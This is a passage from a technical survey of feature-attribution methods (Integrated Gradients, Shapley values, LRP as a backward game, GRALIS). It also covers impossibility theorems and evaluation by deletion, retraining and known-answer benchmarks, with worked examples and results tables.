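| Integrated Gradients | Line from 0 to x | Slopes |
| Gradient×Input | The last stretch of that line as it shrinks to x | Slopes |
| LIME | x with random features removed, exponential weights | Outputs |
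| KernelSHAP | x with random features removed, Shapley's weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |

A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so matching slopes means approximating the function's gradient by a constant. The constant with the smallest squared error is the average gradient over the neighbourhood. For x₁²·x₂ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the fitted slopes are 2/3 and 1/3. On a line from the origin to x, multiplying each average slope by xᵢ gives Integrated Gradients.

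Occlusion fits this framework less naturally. Han and colleagues describe its neighbourhood by vectors with a 1 for one feature and 0 for all the others. Used as ordinary masks, these vectors keep one feature and remove the rest, and the fit for x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1) gives (0, 0). To get occlusion's scores of (1, 1), the loss has to compare the linear model with the drop in output when that one feature is removed, and their proof introduces a loss chosen for this purpose. An ordinary fit would also give these scores if it used the altered copies that let LIME reproduce occlusion.

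Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient and SmoothGrad agree only weakly with Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. The table also helps to explain this result, since the first two methods fit slopes over points scattered around the input, while the other two fit them along the line from the input to the baseline.

Han and colleagues call their main theorem a no-free-lunch theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst loss in some other neighbourhood is at least D. This is because the explanation is itself a linear model, so its loss must reach at least D at some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

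For example, suppose the model is x² for x between 0 and 1, and the loss is the absolute error. The line 2x − 1 fits almost perfectly near x = 1, but is off by 1 at x = 0. The best line for the whole range is x − 1/8, which is never off by more than 1/8. So D is 1/8, and the theorem guarantees that every line is off by at least that much somewhere.

The theorem is true but modest. It restates the fact that a straight line can't match a curve everywhere, and the neighbourhood where the explanation fits poorly may be far from any input that matters to the user. In practice, we should choose the neighbourhood before the method, but the theorem doesn't help us choose it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further and argues that common explanations give a user no new information about a model unless the user can already assume that it is simple or robust.

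Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods with a test they call model recovery. If the model is linear, the explanation should return that model. The gradient passes, since it returns the coefficients wᵢ. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns wᵢxᵢ, which equals the coefficient only where xᵢ = 1. The test suits a user who wants to learn the model's rule, but it selects the wrong method for the investor who wants to know where the capital comes from.

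Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, FullGrad, guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks don't fit the atomic attribution framework. The Taylor framework includes Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, so its fourteen methods don't simply extend the eight that fit the atomic attribution framework.

### Playing the network backwards

LRP and related methods pass scores back through the layers of a network, and the frameworks above mostly leave out the intermediate steps. *Playing the Network Backward* describes this process as a two-player game. It builds on a proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025) that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of such a game.

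In the version that produces gradients, the Stopping Game, a token starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is chooses between two moves:

- Stop, and receive nothing more.
- Continue, and collect the neuron's bias. Chance then moves the token to one of the neuron's inputs, with probabilities in proportion to the sizes of the weights, and all later payoffs grow by a factor equal to the sum of those sizes. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent.

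When the token reaches a feature, the payoff is the feature's value. The game reproduces ReLU because stopping is best exactly when the neuron's total input is negative.

Take ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). Continuing is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so the first player continues. The token goes to x₁ with probability 2/3 and to x₂ with probability 1/3, and the factor is 3. Multiplying the probabilities by the factor gives a weight of 2 at x₁, where the first player is still to move, and 1 at x₂, where the turn has passed to the opponent. We count the opponent's weight as negative and get (2, −1), which is the gradient. At (1, 3), continuing would be worth −1, so the player stops and both scores are 0. The general theorem is that the gradient always arises this way from the game's equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither player can gain by deviating.

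A second version, the Routing Game, produces αβ-LRP. The players choose the route themselves and receive a bonus for spreading their choices over several routes. A temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. At τ = 1, the players choose each route in proportion to its contribution to the neuron. The parameters α and β set the weights of the positive and negative routes. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), α = 1 and β = 0 give scores of (2, 0), while α = 2 and β = 1 give (4, −2). Earlier work had justified the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 but had left the general case open.

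We can also develop new methods by changing the game's rules, such as the value of τ. Suppose two routes contribute 3 and 1. At τ = 1, the players take them 75% and 25% of the time. At τ = 0.4, they take the stronger route 94% of the time, which gives a sharper map.

The researchers tested this on image classifiers. They tuned every method on 50 images and evaluated it on 565 others, for which they knew the exact outline of the object. Localization measures how much of the attribution lies on the object. Pixel flipping measures how much of the model's output survives as the highest-scoring fifth of the image disappears. Sensitivity measures the largest change in the map when the input changes slightly. The table gives results for ViT-B/16, a Transformer for images:

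| Method | Localization (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Exact αβ-LRP | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Tuned Routing Game | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The tuned game also localized best on two convolutional networks, scoring 0.685 against 0.613 for the best competitor on VGG-16 and 0.719 against 0.711 on ResNet-50. It still scored highest on a second set of images, Pascal VOC, with 0.459 against 0.413, even though the researchers retuned only the competitors.

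These results support the new settings more than the theorem. The method that the theorem reproduces, exact αβ-LRP, reaches only 0.509. The improvement comes from changes to the game, such as a lower temperature, that the researchers chose because those changes improved localization. Better localization also doesn't make an explanation more accurate. If a classifier recognizes boats partly by the water, the water should get high scores, and sharper routing can hide the water's role. Pixel flipping, which tests the scores against the model instead of the object's outline, favours the older LRP rules. Even when the researchers tuned the game for faithfulness, it reached only 6.78.

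The framework can also be used to compare the token's paths, not only the final maps. When the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, the distribution of paths soon differed from the original as much as a fully random network's does. But the αβ-LRP maps for the trained and random versions of ViT-B/16 still had a rank correlation of 0.454, the highest of all the methods tested. Two maps can therefore look alike even when the calculations behind them have little in common, which is a serious problem for anyone who sees only the maps.

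The exact theorems hold for ReLU networks. For Transformers, they describe the network with its attention pattern and LayerNorm statistics held fixed, so they don't explain why the network attended to one patch rather than another. The framework doesn't cover methods that remove features. The choice of these two games over others also doesn't follow from anything about the network.

### Weighted contributions

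Fanale's framework, GRALIS, returns to the Riesz theorem but applies it to a list of contributions instead of the model's outputs. Each method has its own list:

| Method | Contributions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every group S | Shapley's weights |
| Integrated Gradients | ∂f/∂xᵢ at every point of the line | xᵢ − x′ᵢ, spread evenly |
| LIME | Output for each altered copy | Coefficients of the regression formula |
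| Grad-CAM without its last step | Gradients times activations | Equal |

Integrated Gradients cannot be represented by a finite measure on the model's outputs. It fits the GRALIS framework because GRALIS takes the model's gradients as given, so the method only has to average them, which is a continuous operation. Standard Grad-CAM falls outside the framework because its last step is nonlinear.

Fanale notes that the theorem guarantees unique weights but allows them to be negative, as they are in Integrated Gradients when a feature is below its baseline value. The theorem also applies to one feature at a time, so different features needn't share a list or a set of weights.

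The theorem also holds for any method if we use a list whose only entry is the method's own score, with a weight of 1, because the score then depends linearly and continuously on the list. This includes even standard Grad-CAM, unless we separately require the entries to be linear in the model, and every linear method still meets that requirement. So unless we restrict the lists further, the theorem can't distinguish good methods from bad ones, or even determine which linear methods belong together. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's version can exclude gradients because it fixes the list as the model's outputs.

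The result also depends on how we measure closeness between lists. Fanale uses their average squared difference. Two lists of slopes along a line can then be very close and still differ at the endpoint, so Gradient×Input, which uses only the endpoint, isn't a continuous function of the list used for Integrated Gradients. It becomes continuous if the average puts all its weight on the endpoint.

Fanale uses the framework to design a method that combines Shapley's weights with path integrals. For each group S, the features in S and feature i move together from the baseline to the input, and feature i gets credit for its own slope along the path. With x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), a zero baseline and no weighting by distance, each feature scores 1/4, so half the output is missing. Fanale proves more generally that, for functions linear in each feature, an interaction among d features receives only 1/d of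 its value. On microscope images of breast tissue, where the method also weights groups by distance, the sum of the scores missed the difference in output by about 0.40 on average. More computation reduces the sampling error but doesn't recover the missing interactions. Two methods can therefore share a common form without a mixture of them keeping their axioms.

### One method, several descriptions

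Occlusion includes interactions in full under functional ANOVA but leaves them out under the Taylor framework. Both descriptions are correct, because functional ANOVA measures interactions from the baseline and the Taylor framework measures them from the input. For example, occlusion gives the scores (1, 1) for x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1). Measured from the baseline, the function consists of a single interaction worth 1, and occlusion gives the full 1 to each feature. Measured from the input, the single-feature terms are worth 1 for each feature and the interactions are worth −1, which occlusion ignores.

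Swapping the input and the baseline turns pure effects into full effects and vice versa, with the sign reversed. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients attributions only change sign, so these methods treat interactions the same way whichever of the two points is the baseline. A claim that a method "accounts for interactions" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the point from which interactions are measured.

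The table compares how the frameworks describe six methods. A dash means the framework doesn't cover the method. The GRALIS entries for occlusion and the gradient follow from Fanale's theorem, although Fanale doesn't list them.

| Method | Removal | Taylor terms | Local fit | Functional ANOVA | Backward game | GRALIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One feature removed | No interactions | Fit to single drops | Full interactions | — | One difference |
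| Baseline Shapley | Average over groups | Interactions split equally | Weighted fit to all groups | Partial interactions | — | Sum of differences |
| Integrated Gradients | — | Interactions split by exponent | Slopes along a line | — | — | Integral of slopes |
| Gradient | — | — | Slopes at the input | — | Stopping Game | One slope |
| αβ-LRP | — | Positive and negative terms kept apart | — | — | Routing Game | — |
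| Grad-CAM | — | Included | Excluded | — | — | Only without its last step |

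## What scores that satisfy the axioms fail to tell

People usually read an attribution to answer a further question, such as whether a higher income would help a rejected applicant or, for an auditor, whether a model relies on postcodes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2022) proves that scores that satisfy completeness and linearity can be no better than guessing for such questions.

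### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Suppose a credit score comes from one of two models:

A(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂

B(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 4·ReLU(x₁ − 1/2) + x₂

Both models output 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 2 at the input (1, 1). The part that depends on x₁ rises steadily from 0 to 1 in A, but in B it climbs to 1.5 at x₁ = 1/2 and then falls back to 1. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give the scores (1, 1) for both models. An applicant who sees only these scores can't tell whether raising x₁ from 1 to 1.2 will raise the output to 2.2, as in A, or lower it to 1.8, as in B.

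The general theorem makes four assumptions:

- The question is about the model's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input, such as whether raising x₁ by 0.2 raises the output.
- The possible models include ones that bend as B does. Piecewise linear functions are enough, so ReLU networks qualify.
- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. If the method uses a distribution of baselines, at least part of it does.
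- The method satisfies completeness and a limited form of linearity: in an additive model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own part.

The last assumption fixes the scores of additive models by giving each feature the change in its own term between baseline and input. These scores don't determine how the model behaves near the input, because we can give the model any slope there and adjust it farther away to keep the total change the same.

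Suppose a reader of A's scores answers "yes, raising x₁ helps" with probability p. B's scores are identical, so the reader gives the same answer for B with the same probability. The reader is therefore right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

The main methods agree on additive models like these two, so agreement between methods is no protection against this failure.

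The auditor also can't conclude from a score of 0 that the model doesn't use a feature. The dummy axiom guarantees only the converse, that a feature the model doesn't use gets a score of 0. If we change the 3 in B to a 2, for example, the part that depends on x₁ rises to 1 and returns to 0 at x₁ = 1. The score of x₁ is then 0, but the model's slope in x₁ at the input is −2.

### Restricting the models or the question

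If we know that the model is linear, we can find a feature's coefficient by dividing its score by its change from the baseline. A weaker restriction can also help. Suppose we know that the slope in x₁ varies by at most 0.5 between baseline and input. An Integrated Gradients score of 1 for a change of 1 means that the average slope is 1, so the slope at the input must be at least 0.5. In B the slope ranges from 3 to −1, which is why we can learn so little from the score about the slope at the input. For a large network, we rarely have a useful limit on how much the slope varies.

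The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It does distinguish the models, giving (1, 1) for A and (−1, 1) for B, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes. If B turned steeply upwards at x₁ = 1.1, the x₁ component of the gradient at the input would still be −1, even though a larger rise in x₁ would help the applicant.

The simplest remedy is to raise x₁ and run the model again. The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might rarely behave like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They conclude that once we have defined the question, repeated runs of the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The number of runs grows quickly when the question covers combinations of features, and trying ten values for each of ten features takes ten billion runs.

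### Equally good models with opposite rankings

Scores that describe one model perfectly may not apply to another model. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then make identical predictions on all the data, but at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Baseline Shapley gives the scores (1, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

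- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.)

They assume that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and some other model scores the second higher. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say x₁ above x₂. If the ranking is also stable, it puts x₁ above x₂ for every model, including the one that scores x₂ higher, so it isn't faithful to that model.

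The proof is correct, but the result is close to a restatement of the definitions. A faithful ranking follows the model and a stable one ignores it, so they must clash whenever the models differ. The theorem doesn't show that the scores of either model are wrong. A bank that wants to explain the model it actually uses needs only faithfulness. The result matters more to a medical researcher who wants to learn from the scores which of two blood measurements is linked to a disease. (Caraker and colleagues also summarize Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is a mistake, since Integrated Gradients satisfies both.)

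If training is random and treats two features alike, neither feature has an advantage, so models should split evenly, with each feature ahead in half of the runs. This argument requires exact ties to have probability zero, which Caraker and colleagues support only informally.

Conditional SHAP avoids the problem for perfect copies, which always get equal scores, but not for imperfect ones. For example, if both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional scores for a model that outputs x₁ have average absolute values of about 0.50 for x₁ and 0.36 for x₂. For a model that outputs x₂, the two values are swapped.

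Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas with the proof assistant Lean. The impossibility theorem needs only the assumption about opposite rankings. Their numerical predictions need further axioms about how splits are chosen in boosted trees, which are trained one after another to correct earlier errors. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, these axioms imply that the trees split on one feature 5.26 times as often as on the other. In simulations, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. Checking the proofs in Lean guarantees that the predictions follow from the axioms, but not that real trees satisfy those axioms.

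To see how common the instability is, they trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features. But a dataset with many features has many pairs, and one unstable pair of unimportant features is enough to make the whole dataset count as unstable. The survey therefore doesn't support their statement that the most important feature changes in 68% of the datasets.

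*Signal or noise*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, provides independent evidence. Networks that differed only in their random seed all performed well, but their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52. Two equally accurate networks can compute different functions, so implementation invariance doesn't apply here, although the study presents the result as a conflict with that axiom.

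Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the average gap between two features is small compared with its random variation. This makes the ranking more stable but incomplete, because tied features are left unordered. The average describes what models of this kind tend to learn, so it may be wrong about the model in use.

### Irrelevant features with the largest Shapley values

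Shapley values can also mislead about a single model that we know completely. In the earlier two-feature example from Létoffé and colleagues, the feature that guaranteed the output scored 0 and the irrelevant one scored 1/4. That model had unusual output values, but the same problem occurs with ordinary yes-or-no classifiers.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree with four features that are each 0 or 1. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), changing x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone changes the prediction. Fixing these three guarantees the prediction whatever x₁ is, and no smaller set does. So x₁ is irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms.

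A simple rule shows how this can happen. Let the model output 1 if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0, 0, 0) it outputs 0, and x₁ is again irrelevant. Here is the average output when the remaining features vary at random:

| Number of x₂, x₃, x₄ fixed at 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ varies | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| x₁ fixed at 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
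| Contribution of x₁ | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of the four contributions, about 0.17. The other three features each score about −0.12. The model can output 1 only if x₁ = 0, so learning that x₁ = 0 doubles the average output as long as some other feature is still unknown. Once we know all the others, learning x₁ doesn't change the average output.

The same effect can occur without averaging over random inputs. Baseline Shapley with the baseline (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, gives x₁ a score of 1/4 and each of the others −1/12.

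*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) finds that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values, relevant ones can have values of 0, and both can happen in the same prediction. These values are exact, so better sampling wouldn't help. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misrankings exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, but doesn't establish how common they are.

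Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function rather than Shapley's formula. They replace it with the earlier game, in which only sufficient groups have the value 1. The scores for the rule above then become (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

This holds for every model. Suppose adding feature i turns an insufficient group into a sufficient one. Every smallest sufficient set inside the new group must contain i, since otherwise the old group would already be sufficient, so i is relevant. An irrelevant feature therefore never changes a group's value and scores 0. A relevant feature completes at least one sufficient set and never lowers a group's value, so its score is positive.

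The new value function removes the misrankings but also discards information about the size of each feature's effect. For models with numeric outputs, we have to choose a tolerance δ and treat outputs that differ by at most δ as the same. Suppose the model is 10x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), where each feature runs from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.5, we need to fix both features to guarantee the output, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2), even though x₁ has ten times the effect of x₂. With δ = 1, fixing x₁ is enough and the scores are (1, 0). Baseline Shapley with a zero baseline gives (10, 1), which is more useful to someone who wants to know how much each feature contributes.

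### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests compare attribution methods experimentally, but they may not settle which definition is right, because their results depend on the value used to replace features. In a deletion test, we replace the features one by one, starting with the highest score, and record how fast the output falls. In an insertion test, we start with every feature replaced and restore them in the same order, and a faster rise is better. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the replacement value decides which methods score best, even on a linear model. If we replace features with zeros, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1, the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal.

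We can see why from the earlier model of an investor's capital, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with 1,000 in the first investment and 10 in the second. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the forecast by 1,050 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 100, so methods that rank x₁ first, such as Gradient×Input, do better on the test. The noise adds half a dollar on average, which raises the forecast by about 0.53 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. If the test counts the size of the change regardless of direction, the gradient now does better, because it ranks x₂ first. Each replacement assumes one of the two questions that these methods answer, so we can't use the test to choose between the questions.

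Picard and colleagues found the same dependence in a network that classifies photographs. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods and over 2,000 images, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. Insertion gave more stable rankings across 11 replacements, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. They think methods score well on insertion mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. None of the existing replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic. They designed a replacement image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer at zero, which is a better compromise.

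If we accept such a test as the definition of a good explanation, we can optimize it directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) trains a second network to produce rankings that maximize the area under the insertion curve. The top features of a ranking can form the best group of every size only if each best group contains the next smaller one, which isn't always true. Suppose the model outputs the larger of x₁·x₂ and 0.8·x₃, and we explain its output at (1, 1, 1), setting features that haven't been inserted to zero. The best single feature is x₃, which gives 0.8, but the best pair is x₁ and x₂, which gives 1.

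The best feature order for this model also differs between the two tests. The best insertion order starts with x₃, which gives outputs of 0.8, 0.8 and 1. The best deletion order removes x₁ or x₂ first and then x₃, which gives 0.8, 0 and 0. Removing x₃ first would leave the output at 1. Møller and colleagues show that the two areas carry the same information if both tests use the same replacement, but their version of deletion removes the lowest-ranked features first. Their result doesn't apply to the usual version, which removes the highest-ranked features first.

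### Retraining the model

One weakness of deletion tests is that the model was never trained on images with missing pixels. ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids this by removing the highest-scoring pixels from every image and retraining the network before measuring its accuracy. If the scores identify the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall sharply. For many popular methods, it fell no more than when pixels were removed at random.

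*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces this result to negative scores. Pixels with negative scores stay in the image, and they can still help to identify the class. For example, suppose a network assigns three classes equal probability, and a feature then adds 1 to the raw score of the first class and 2 to the raw scores of the other two. The probability of the first class falls from 0.33 to about 0.16, so the feature gets a negative score for that probability, although it raised the class's raw score. A retrained network can learn to use such features once the stronger evidence is gone.

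They therefore keep the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, and retrain only the network's last layer, which can be about 100 times faster than full retraining. In a companion test, they remove the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. A good method should keep accuracy high in the first test and make it drop in the second. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves as the share of removed pixels rises from 10% to 90%, so higher is better:

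| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | — | 72.5 | — |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | — | 20.0 | — |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | — | 21.7 | — |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| ImageNet, SwinT | −5.0 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

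These results can't independently confirm that Integrated Gradients is the better definition. Cai and colleagues expected it to win because of its theory, and they count its wins as evidence that the new tests work. They also use the same baseline to define a missing pixel in the test and in Integrated Gradients, and on the linear model this kind of match determined which method won.

The collapse on SwinT, a Transformer for images, is more informative because it goes against their expectations. They suggest that the gradient may be nearly flat along most of the path, which would also explain why Gradient×Input does so badly, or that effects may cancel. For example, in the model (x₁ − x₂)², Integrated Gradients gives both features 0 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, although changing either one alone changes the output. They suggest that averaging over several paths would solve this, and that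 this is why the smoothed version does well. But the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so completeness and symmetry force both scores to be 0, even after averaging over a symmetric set of paths.

### Benchmarks with known answers

We could instead build models whose correct scores we know, but we would first have to agree on what makes a score correct. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, although x₂ alone has no statistical association with the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats a non-zero score for such a feature as a fault, and finds this fault in the gradient, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LRP. But the model uses x₂, with a coefficient of −1, so a score of 0 would be correct only if the scores were meant to explain the signal rather than the model.

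*XAI-Units* tests how well methods explain a model, one kind of behaviour at a time, using small handcrafted networks paired with artificial data. Most of the networks have ten features, and each method explains 1,000 test inputs. The table gives the mean squared error for four kinds of behaviour: features that cancel others, features that change the weight of others, features whose value of 0 matters, and a logical OR.

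| Method | Cancelling | Interacting | Meaningful zero | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

The best method depends on the behaviour, but some of the differences between methods don't come from their definitions. KernelSHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, so with the same baseline they would agree given enough samples. *XAI-Units* explains KernelSHAP's errors by its use of a linear approximation, but that approximation gives exact Shapley values for any model when every group of features is included. The large gap on the logical OR is therefore probably a sampling error.

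The correct scores also depend on how the benchmark defines them. It resets features to a baseline, usually 0, which favours methods that do something similar. The text test used a small language model trained to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contained a trigger word, and measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. Occlusion scored a perfect 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. Occlusion suits this test because a single word decides the response. If the prompt contained the trigger word twice, occlusion would presumably give both copies a score near 0, as it did for the two features of max(x₁, x₂).

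The benchmark is most convincing where the answer follows from the dummy axiom. In one test, some features add the same amount to the raw score of every class, so they can't affect the probabilities and should score 0. Integrated Gradients had no error on this test, but DeepLIFT, as implemented in the popular software library Captum, had an average error of 62.9. The researchers found that Captum applied a normalization step to the probabilities, although DeepLIFT's designers had intended it for the raw class scores. When the researchers explained the raw scores and normalized those, the error fell to 0.
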